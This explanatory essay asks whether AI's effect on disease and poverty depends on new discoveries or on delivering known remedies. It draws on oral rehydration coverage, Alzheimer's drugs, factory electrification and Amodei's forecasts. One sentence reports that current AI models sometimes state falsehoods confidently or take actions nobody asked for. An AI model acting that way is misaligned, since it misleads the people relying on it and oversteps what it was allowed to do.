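# Does AI need new scientific breakthroughs to change the world, or mainly the execution of known solutions?

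## What counts as a known solution and what counts as a breakthrough

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how it could help most with problems such as disease, poverty and climate change. Some think the main problems already have solutions that nobody has fully carried out, so smarter machines would help little. Others expect AI's largest effects to come from new discoveries, and a third group expects them to come from machines doing ordinary work at scale. Whether AI itself needs a new scientific idea to keep improving is a separate question. Much of the disagreement over AI's effects depends on what counts as a solution, and two illnesses show why that is hard to settle.

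Severe diarrhoea can kill a small child by draining the body of water and salts. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends replacing these with oral rehydration salts, a mixture of salts and sugar dissolved in clean water. According to WHO's *Diarrhoeal disease* (2024), the treatment costs a few cents, yet diarrhoea kills about 444,000 children under five every year. A patient with Alzheimer's disease will decline even with unlimited money and an excellent hospital, because nobody knows how to cure the disease. Dementia affects more than 57 million people, and Alzheimer's accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of cases, according to UN News' *New guidance offers hope for reducing the global toll of dementia* (2026).

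The child needs execution, meaning everything it takes to get a known remedy to the people who need it: money, labour, building, logistics, law and consent. The Alzheimer's patient is waiting for a discovery, which means learning something about the world, or about what can be made, that nobody knew before. People call a discovery a "breakthrough" when it turns out to matter a great deal. Nobody can know that in advance, so "discovery" is the more useful term.

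### Efficacy and coverage

How much good a remedy does depends on its efficacy and its coverage. Efficacy is how much of a harm the remedy prevents among those who receive it. Coverage is the share of people needing the remedy who receive it. For example, *Mapping geographical inequalities in oral rehydration therapy coverage* defines coverage as the proportion of children with diarrhoea who received oral rehydration salts.

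Health planners multiply the two. Fischer Walker and Walker (2014), in *The Lives Saved Tool (LiST) as a model for diarrhea mortality reduction*, describe a widely used model of child deaths that works this way. Suppose a country has 10,000 diarrhoea deaths a year and introduces a vaccine that prevents half the deaths among the children who get it, and half the children get it. Then

deaths remaining = 10,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 7,500.

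A second remedy with the same efficacy and coverage applies only to the 7,500 and leaves 5,625, so the model never counts the same saved life twice.

The calculation multiplies effectiveness by coverage, so the benefit of improving one depends on the level of the other. In community studies that Fischer Walker and Walker cite, rehydration salts cut diarrhoea deaths by 69 per cent where 74 per cent of children received them. Reviewers extrapolated linearly from that result and estimated a 93 per cent cut at full coverage. Coverage in sub-Saharan Africa was 40 per cent in 2022, according to UNICEF's *Diarrhoea remains a leading killer of young children*. At those figures, the salts prevent about 37 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise occur. A new salt that saved every child who received it would raise that to 40 per cent at the same coverage, while doubling coverage of the existing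 salts would raise it to 74 per cent.

The 93 per cent efficacy figure is an extrapolation and may be too high for today's patients. WHO notes that dehydration used to cause most of these deaths, but that other causes, such as septic bacterial infections, probably account for a growing share. Even if the true efficacy were only 60 per cent, doubling coverage would still save more children than making the salt fully effective. For Alzheimer's, by contrast, efficacy is near zero, so giving a drug to every patient would achieve almost nothing.

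Coverage changes over time through diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries after someone has invented it. Coverage of the salts in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 34 to 40 per cent between 2012 and 2022, which is very slow for something so cheap. Household poverty explains less of this than one might guess. UNICEF found that 42 per cent of sick children in the poorest fifth of households worldwide received the salts, and only 48 per cent in the richest fifth.

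### Research and productivity

Research and development (R&D) is organised, paid work aimed at new knowledge or new products. To decide what counts as R&D, many statistical offices follow the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. An activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome and systematic, and other people must be able to reproduce or use the results. For example, a routine autopsy is medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. Adapting available knowledge without trying to extend it does not count as R&D.

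That boundary is close to the one between discovery and execution, with two differences. First, R&D is an effort that may not produce a discovery. Second, R&D can be about execution. The OECD excludes ordinary vocational training but includes new training methods. A study of why nurses withhold an old remedy can therefore produce a discovery, even though the remedy has not changed.

Economists often try to measure the effects of new knowledge with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains it with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people with hand tools, who dig a mile a day. Bob also digs a mile a day, with two people and an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers. Bob's output per worker is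 five times Alice's, but their TFP is equal because their combined inputs cost the same. Carlos has the same crew and machine as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is 50 per cent higher.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* gives the basic formula as Q = A × f(K, L), where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A corresponds to TFP. Statisticians cannot observe A, so they subtract the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output and call the remainder TFP growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive firms. Carlos may have invented nothing and simply be good at scheduling. Bob adopted a powerful machine, but at the price he paid, his TFP did not rise. A rise in TFP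 is therefore weak evidence of discovery unless other evidence supports it.

### A strict test and a loose one

A known solution is a remedy that already works in practice somewhere, at a scale that matters, using existing knowledge and technology. Rehydration salts qualify because the community studies showed that they work. The wider set of measures against childhood infection also qualifies, because whole regions have carried them out. The leading infectious diseases cause 54 per cent of deaths under five in sub-Saharan Africa, 9 per cent in Europe and Northern America, and 6 per cent in Australia and New Zealand, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026).

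A remedy can pass the strict test and still solve only part of a problem, because the test doesn't measure how well the remedy works. A remedy that works in one country may also need a lot of adapting for the next. The test is also conservative in that it excludes things engineers are confident they could build but have not yet built.

The loose test counts a problem as having a known solution if we know what would help. Dementia shows how much this test changes the answer. In July 2026 WHO issued new guidelines on exercise, tobacco, blood pressure, air pollution and other risk factors. UN News reported that addressing such risks may prevent or delay up to 45 per cent of dementia cases. By the loose test, as many as 4.5 million of the nearly 10 million new cases diagnosed each year already have a known solution.

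WHO's own announcement, which appears in the World Federation of Neurology's *Dementia Prevention* (2026), states more cautiously that up to 45 per cent of the *risks* "can be attributed to" factors that people can modify. This figure is an estimate of how much less dementia there would be without those factors, not a measured result from a country that has addressed them all. A remedy would be a programme that removes the factors, among people who mostly already know they should smoke less and exercise more, and lowers dementia years later. Parts of such a programme exist, such as treatment for high blood pressure, which is already routine.

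New drugs complicate the Alzheimer's example but don't overturn it. The World Alzheimer Report for 2026 concluded that the disease is no longer "untreatable" because drugs from the past five years modestly slow early decline, according to Cassella (2026), in *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*. Most of the debate is about drugs that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* reports that a review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants found effects on decline that were "absent or trivial". Susan Kohlhaas, research director of a British charity, objected in Nursing in Practice that only two of the 17 trials tested the medicines now approved in the UK. Her objection is fair, because an average that includes many failed drugs is weak evidence about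 the two that were approved. But even the World Alzheimer Report describes only a modest slowing.

A newer drug, diranersen, acts on a different protein, tau. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that patients on one dose declined 38 per cent less over 96 weeks than the comparison group. The difference was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale. The trial missed its main goal, the two-year figures come from an extension in which patients knew what they were taking, and the results did not vary with the dose as researchers had expected. By the strict test, Alzheimer's has at best a weakly effective treatment.

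The loose test is too broad because almost every problem has a known solution under it. Even war does, since it would end if the armies went home. The strict test gives fewer known solutions and a more useful count.

### Three claims that people run together

When WHO and its partners published the estimate that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, Li Junhua, a UN under-secretary-general, said, "We know how to prevent these deaths." Li called for political commitment, investment in primary health care and better data. In other words, Li was claiming that the solutions are known and that execution is the obstacle. In arguments about AI, people often conclude from these two claims that AI will matter little.

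The two claims about child deaths are compatible. If a remedy passes the strict test and the harm continues, either too few people are getting the remedy or it prevents only part of the harm. When a remedy has high efficacy but reaches only 40 per cent of the people who need it, most of the remaining harm is due to poor execution.

The claim about AI follows from them only with the extra premise that AI can supply nothing but discoveries, or at least that it can do little of the work of execution. Much of that work is thinking, reading and talking, such as forecasting how many sachets a district will need, training a new health worker, checking an invoice, or answering a frightened parent at night. If machines could do much of this cheaply and well, AI would have a great deal to do in a world full of known solutions.

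Someone who doubts AI's importance can defend the extra premise for other parts of execution. A government may understand a health programme and still decline to pay for it. Children in fragile and conflict-affected countries are nearly three times as likely as other children to die before the age of five, and better supply forecasts do not make the roads there safe. It is a factual question how much of execution is work a machine can do and how much depends on money, power and consent, and the answer probably differs between problems.

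AI won't necessarily solve a problem just because the problem needs a discovery. For example, researchers had to follow patients for 96 weeks to learn what 96 weeks of diranersen treatment did, and they still needed a larger trial afterward.

### Three routes from AI to the world

AI could make discoveries, do the work of execution, or change what people choose to do. Choice deserves separate attention even though consent is part of execution, as an experiment in India shows. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) investigated why health workers who know that rehydration salts save lives so often fail to prescribe them. They studied more than 2,000 providers in 253 towns in Karnataka and Bihar.

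The researchers sent actors, unannounced, to health providers to describe a two-year-old with diarrhoea. Some actors asked for oral rehydration salts, some asked for antibiotics, and some gave no preference. Some of those who gave no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider would not profit from recommending a more expensive one. In half the towns, chosen at random, the researchers also gave providers a six-week supply of the salts.

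When the actor expressed no preference, 28 per cent of providers prescribed or handed over the salts, compared with 55 per cent when the actor asked for them. Free supplies raised the share by 7 percentage points on average. Removing the profit motive made a difference at pharmacies but not on average. Providers believed only 18 per cent of their patients wanted the salts, but in household surveys patients named them as their favourite treatment. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this mistaken belief explains 42 per cent of the failure to prescribe, lack of stock 6 per cent and financial incentives 5 per cent, which leaves nearly half unexplained.

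So an AI system that ran the supply chain flawlessly would have recovered only a little of the loss in those towns. Persuading parents to ask for the salts, or telling providers what their patients really want, might have recovered much more. An AI system that persuades parents could also do harm if it led them to ask for antibiotics their children did not need.

As of December 2026, AI has some capacity on all three routes. The strongest systems are language models that work as agents, planning and using software to pursue a goal through many steps, alone or in teams. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have produced new results in mathematics and biology. More than a billion people use AI, so it already reaches a large share of the people whose choices matter. Robots still do little of the world's physical work. The models also sometimes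 state falsehoods confidently or take actions nobody asked for, and their developers' methods for catching this are imperfect. These faults matter more in a clinic than in a draft of a computer program.

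## The view that solutions exist and execution is the obstacle

Two arguments lead people to expect AI to do little, or little soon, about problems such as disease, poverty and climate change. According to the political-will argument, the world lacks the will, money and fair distribution of power to use existing knowledge, and AI cannot supply them. According to the slow-diffusion argument, even excellent inventions take decades to have large effects because firms, laws and habits must adapt to them. The two arguments are compatible, but they imply different forecasts. If the political-will argument is right, AI will leave the main problems roughly as they are until politics changes, whereas if only the slow-diffusion argument is right, AI could change the world as thoroughly as electricity did and take about as long.

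### The political-will argument

Some statements of this argument are replies to the heads of AI companies. In September 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an essay called "The Intelligence Age". It predicted "massive prosperity", as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported, and listed fixing the climate among the triumphs to come. The critics' case runs roughly as follows:

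1. Remedies for the worst problems already exist, and they work.
2. They do not reach everyone because people with money and power decline to pay for them, or profit from things as they are.
3. AI supplies intelligence. It does not make anyone more willing to pay, and it does not give power to people who lack it.
4. So AI will do little about the worst problems unless politics changes first.

The writer Naomi Klein made this case about climate change in a 2023 essay in The Guardian. Scientists have told governments for decades to cut emissions and leave fossil fuels in the ground. Klein attributes the failure to act to conflicting interests rather than a lack of intelligence, because following the advice would wipe out trillions of dollars of fossil fuel assets.

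Jacobin's *Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems We Don't Have* (2024) applies the same reasoning to care. It blames "institutionalized neglect" for the state of the care that ageing populations get. AI might take over some office jobs, but on this view it won't help people look after one another. If a care home has too few nurses because nobody will fund them, a better theory of nursing won't fix the shortage.

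*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) is a more recent defence of the third premise. It criticises writers who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work, to do away with human institutions and leave only progress. If institutions decide who gets what, AGI would have to work through them, as people do.

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil takes a milder position in *Invention and Innovation* (2023). He suggests that improving existing knowledge and "making it universally available" might help more people sooner than hoping for breakthroughs, though he describes this as a plea for better balance, not an argument against pursuing inventions. A review by the IET, a British engineering institution, quotes his definition of innovation as "introducing, adopting, and mastering" new things, which is much closer to execution than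 to discovery.

Much of Smil's evidence concerns inventions that disappointed. Electronic health records were supposed to save doctors time, but in a 2018 Stanford Medicine survey, 74 per cent of the doctors who responded said the records system had increased their workload, and 69 per cent said it took time away from patients. IBM promoted Watson as a medical AI, then announced in January 2022 that it was selling Watson and leaving health care. These cases show that people oversell technology. They are weak evidence about what AI can do now, because AI has improved greatly since 2022. They also don't show that will is what's lacking, because the doctors had the will and the money to buy the records systems, and the systems were badly designed.

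If the political-will argument is right, progress on problems with known solutions should follow budgets, laws and elections, and hardly change when better AI is released. The gains from AI should also go mostly to people who can already pay. Fast Company Middle East's *The problem with Sam Altman’s vision for a ‘shared prosperity’ from AI* raised that worry in reply to Altman's essay. It would be evidence against the argument if the share of people receiving a known remedy rose steeply somewhere after AI arrived, while the government and budget stayed the same.

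### When lack of will means high cost

The main reply is that "lack of will" is often another name for high cost, and technology can lower costs. Suppose a programme would bring a benefit *b*, officials give the people who would benefit a weight *w*, and the programme costs *c*. The officials go ahead if

*w* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose a health programme costs $100 per child (*c*) and officials value the result at $60 (*w*), so the programme doesn't go ahead. A campaigner would say *w* is too low and an economist would say *c* is too high, and both descriptions fit the facts equally well. If AI took over enough of the planning, training and paperwork to cut the cost to $50, the programme would go ahead even though officials cared no more than before.

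The reply is a good one for governments that care somewhat. It fails where *w* is close to zero, for instance because the government is persecuting the minority who would benefit. It also fails where a powerful group would lose from the remedy, as in Klein's example, because that group's loss is added to the cost. Cheaper clean energy does not reduce what the owners of coal and oil stand to lose, and may increase it, although it can let buyers switch without waiting for a government to act.

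Neither side's explanation, will or cost, fits every case. Both rest on the assumption that someone has weighed the remedy correctly and turned it down. But in the Indian experiment with oral rehydration salts, the largest obstacle the researchers identified was providers' mistaken belief about what patients wanted.

The clearest support for the cost reply is that American factory owners wanted to make money, yet took about forty years to adopt electric power. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing steam- and water-powered plants that still worked was unprofitable. Electrification sped up after 1914 to 1917, when the real price of electricity from regional power companies fell substantially.

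### How electricity reached the factory

The same history is the main evidence for the slow-diffusion argument, which has a different structure:

1. An invention changes the world when people use it, not when someone invents it.
2. To get much out of a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses in most of the economy, people need new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and laws.
3. Those changes take decades.
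4. AI is a general-purpose technology, and making it more capable does not speed up most of those changes.
5. So AI's largest effects will take decades to arrive, even if its capabilities advance quickly.

According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and within about two years electric motors were driving machinery in factories. Atack and Bateman compiled horsepower figures for American manufacturing in *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online*, from which the share of power supplied by electric motors can be calculated.

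| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | 39% |
| 1919 | 55% |
| 1925 | 73% |
| 1929 | 82% |

Other counts differ slightly. Devine (1983) puts the share at about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used electric motors.

How factories used the motors mattered more than how many they had. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three stages of change. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor.

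Only the last stage made large gains possible. The energy savings were slight, but without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant. These gains required constructing a new building or thoroughly rearranging an old one, so an owner who bought a motor in 1900 and attached it to the old shaft gained very little.

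The productivity figures fit this account. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration occurred in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

Electricity was not the only common cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped with the war, and laws of 1921 and 1924 kept it from resuming. Hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher in real terms than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to reorganise, and the investment climate of the 1920s made it easier to finance new plants. Evidence from individual factories is thin because the original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification*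 (2025) relied on state reports from North Carolina to study the change factory by factory. The long delay is not in dispute, but electricity's share of the later surge is less certain.

From 1989, the economic historian Paul David used the electrification story to explain why computers seemed to do so little for productivity. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. David's explanation was that a new general-purpose technology needs new plant, skills, kinds of firm, laws and habits of mind, and that putting these in place typically takes "decades,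 rather than years".

There is a duller explanation, which David also discusses. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware earned only about 0.9 per cent of national income in the years around 1990, and software 0.7 per cent. Their stocks were growing by roughly 17 and 15 per cent a year, so together they added

0.9 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26

percentage points to annual growth. On this account computers had small effects because they were still a small part of the economy. David accepted that this might be valid but thought that it left the collapse in productivity growth unexplained.

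### AI as normal technology

The best-known application of this history to AI is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compare AI to electricity and say they expect it to have profound effects. By "normal", which some readers misunderstand, they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and not as an exception to history.

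Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk given at a World Bank conference, goes through them:

- **Methods.** Researchers find new capabilities, such as those of language models. They tend to crowd into the same few ideas, which slows the search for others.
- **Products.** Companies turn a capability into something useful. A model that passes the bar exam is not yet a product for lawyers, who don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. It may also be right often enough to impress people but not often enough to rely on.
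- **Early adoption.** Individuals learn to use the product, which takes time, and in dangerous settings they have to test it first.
- **Adaptation.** Organisations, laws and social norms change, as factories did in the 1920s.

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, gives another reason people misjudge the gap between capabilities and products. The tasks easiest to turn into a benchmark, or standard test, are the least like messy professional work, so test scores rise well ahead of usefulness.

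The fourth premise of the slow-diffusion argument is that better AI won't remove these limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor defend it by pointing out that many of them lie outside the AI system. Often the part of a job that AI speeds up is not the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose getting a clinic built takes 100 days of preparing plans and 900 days of waiting for permits, land and builders. AI that prepared the plans instantly would cut the total from 1,000 days to 900, and a far more capable AI would cut it no further. Their own example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay in replacing it.

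AI has become capable in radiology without having the expected effect. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. This is good evidence that AI does not quickly replace a profession. It is weaker evidence on whether patients benefit, since a hospital that reads scans faster may also order more of them.

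*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions shifted the balance between great powers in favour of countries that could spread a technology through their economies, not necessarily the country that pioneered it. This supports the slow-diffusion argument only indirectly, because a country can gain on its rivals by adopting a technology in half the time they take, whether that means fifteen years instead of thirty or two instead of four.

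If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's economic effects should build up over decades, and a sudden jump in capabilities should make little difference to the pace. They warned readers against treating a disappointing model as confirmation of their view, or an impressive one as refutation, so the advances in mathematics and programming since then don't count against it. A rise in productivity across most industries, like that of the 1920s, would count against it if it came within a few years of the technology's arrival. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, but they expected 2027 to be "pretty much like the world in 2025". That expectation has held up far better for hospitals and building sites than for mathematics and programming.

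### Whether AI is spreading faster than electricity did

Critics of the slow-diffusion argument usually reply that AI is already spreading much faster than earlier technologies. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls AI the "fastest-diffusing technology in human history".

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. They also note that ChatGPT took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million.

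Both examples are weaker now. Growth picked up again, and more than a billion people now use AI. Few people used the thinking models partly because they had to pick them from a menu, and the guide reports that use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This shows a gap between models and products, but a software update closed much of it, whereas factory owners had to put up new buildings.

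Figures for businesses are more informative than user counts. The share of European Union businesses using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates that this is growth of about 27 per cent a year, and finds growth of 52 per cent a year in a shorter OECD series. At those rates, the share doubles in about three years and in under two years, respectively. Electric motors' fastest decade in the table was 1899 to 1909, when their share grew by about 18 per cent a year and doubled roughly every four years. In the United States, the polling firm Gallup found that AI use at work nearly doubled in two years (cited in Anthropic 2025).

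These comparisons flatter AI because they measure different things. A business counts as a user if it applies AI to a single function, while the electricity figures measure how much of the work the motors did. The closest equivalent for AI is its share of working time. Narayanan's talk gives figures of 40 per cent of American adults using generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If AI makes those hours about 25 per cent more productive, which is what the talk's numbers imply, labour productivity rises by

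0.25 × 0.5% = 0.125% to 0.25 × 3.5% = 0.875%.

That is small compared with the talk of revolution, but large compared with electricity's share at the same age. Electric motors supplied roughly a quarter of one per cent of factory horsepower in 1889, about six years after the first factory motors, according to Atack and Bateman's figures. AI had passed that level within about two years of ChatGPT's launch. Hours of use and horsepower are different measures, but AI is well ahead on the nearest available comparison.

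Adopting a technology quickly doesn't guarantee quick benefits. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study based on ChatGPT data, notes that in earlier research on general-purpose technologies, adopting a technology did not mean using it effectively, which took experiments, further investment and organisational changes. An article from the International Monetary Fund (2025) described AI's contribution to productivity so far as modest and predicted that using AI fully would require new ways of working, as steam and electricity did.

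Some of the causes that delayed electrification do not apply to AI. Office workers already have computers and internet connections, so their employers do not have to wait for old equipment to wear out, as factory owners did. The history of electrification therefore probably overstates how long AI will take to spread through office work. It may be a fair guide for hospitals, construction and government, where buildings, safety rules and laws limit how fast AI can be adopted.

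*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes a more fundamental reply, that AI could do some of the adapting itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent might learn how a particular firm works, rewrite its procedures, train its staff and fix whatever stops people from using the AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects to the original essay's reasoning, arguing that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies.

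Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI can improve itself. They maintain that limits outside an AI system will hold even then, because a better design does not remove them. That seems right for licensing, liability and public consent, at least while people keep the final say. It is less convincing for the slow learning inside firms, which took so much time in the 1920s, because that learning consists largely of work that AI agents are starting to do.

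## The view that new discoveries would change the most

People who expect AI's largest effects to come from discovery have in mind problems like Alzheimer's disease, which more political will and faster adoption of known solutions would not cure. Dario Amodei made the fullest case for this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He has worked in biology and neuroscience. He also runs Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

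His forecast starts only when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, creating what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with each copy working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

### What would limit a country of geniuses

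Amodei rejects two extreme views: that such a system would transform the world within days, and that it would add very little because data and society set the pace. He asks instead about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task gets done when people apply more or better thinking and all else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. More intelligence likewise adds little when the bottleneck is something else. He lists five possible bottlenecks:

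1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that vast computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
4. People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight.
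5. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He expects most of these limits to loosen with time. Researchers might use cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think that most of the limits outside an AI system will remain however capable the system becomes.

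### From one major discovery a year to ten

For biology, the argument runs as follows:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress. Most of these are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.
2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.
3. Powerful AI would supply the talent.
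4. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.
5. So AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei gives three reasons for the second premise. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists could often have made them years earlier. And the discoveries often come from small projects that nobody thought promising, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. He adds that many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue them at the same time. He limits his estimate to a tenfold increase because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on others.

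The fourth premise matters more than it may seem. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress, and AI speeds them up tenfold but leaves everything else alone. The overall speed would be

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

times today's. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years would bring about 27. To get the full century, the routine work of biology has to speed up as well.

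Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle. Amodei replies that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. His answer is good for diseases that act quickly but poor for preventing Alzheimer's, because a trial of even a perfect preventive drug couldn't show a benefit until enough people in the comparison group had fallen ill.

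If all goes well, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's and eliminate most cancer. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, and notes that the death rate has been falling by about 2 per cent a year. A century at that pace would leave 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 of today's rate, a fall of 87 per cent. A 95 per cent fall would take about 148 years, so his forecast requires more than a compressed century. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which more biologists would not speed up.

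### Why some discoveries came late

The claim that scientists could have made discoveries earlier is the easiest of the three reasons to check. CRISPR is part of the immune system of bacteria. According to Amodei, scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

Biologists knew very little about CRISPR in the 1980s. In 1987 a Japanese team reported odd, repeated stretches of DNA in a gut bacterium but did not know what they were for. In 2005 three groups reported that the sequences between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which was the main clue that they belonged to an immune system. The groups could find these matches only because other laboratories had by then sequenced enough viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier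 and their colleagues showed how to aim the system at a chosen piece of DNA.

So 18 of the 25 years passed before anyone had the main clue. If better thinking had eliminated only the last seven years, CRISPR would have arrived 1.4 times as fast, far less than ten times. That calculation understates Amodei's case, since a brilliant researcher in 1990 might have guessed that the repeats mattered and looked for the missing sequences. But biologists in 1990 had many unexplained oddities to choose from, and this one was obviously worth a career only in hindsight. Millions of AI researchers could look into all of them, so the example supports having more researchers at least as much as having cleverer ones.

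Discussing mRNA vaccines, Amodei says that discoveries are also often delayed for years because the scientific community does not support promising work. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the research behind the vaccines, spent years failing to win grants. She already had the idea, and a thousand more people with good ideas would have faced the same grant committees. AI might still have helped by judging proposals better or by making the early experiments cheap enough to do without a grant.

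The other two reasons are suggestive but weak. The same people may succeed repeatedly because a first success brings money, equipment and good students. And a list of successful small projects leaves out the ones that failed.

AI has since made a discovery of the kind the argument depends on. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude searched existing DNA databases and found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), and one biologist said it was essentially the same as unpublished work by a team in Copenhagen. Finding out what it does will take laboratory work.

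### What Amodei concedes about execution

Amodei is less confident that AI can reduce poverty and inequality than that it can invent things. He writes that economies are complex and involve many constraints from people, such as corruption, weak institutions and patients who distrust treatments that work. He guesses that "maybe 50%" of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He calls growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace.

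He is optimistic about health partly because past campaigns eradicated smallpox, and partly because he hopes that AI will improve logistics and that some inventions, such as single-dose vaccines and gene drives against mosquitoes, will be easier to deliver. He also says that medicines generally get used once they are developed, but oral rehydration salts, which doctors have had since the 1970s, are a counterexample. Their use in sub-Saharan Africa has recently grown by 6 percentage points a decade. At that pace, a new remedy would take more than 80 years to reach half the people who need it.

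Childhood vaccines are a better precedent for him. The share of the world's infants who received the full course against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from about a fifth in 1980 to about three-quarters in 1990. Health agencies and governments ran a large campaign to achieve this, using vaccines that were decades old. His guess of 50 per cent is therefore possible, but it depends on people organising and paying for delivery, as he acknowledges.

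### How the forecast has changed since 2024

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay mostly about the dangers of AI, Amodei keeps the forecast and widens it to a century of "scientific and economic progress" in a decade. He also recalls suggesting in 2024 that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible, but he leaves out two qualifications from the earlier essay. There, 10 per cent was the rate several East Asian economies had achieved while catching up with rich countries, and 20 per cent was the dream scenario for poor countries.

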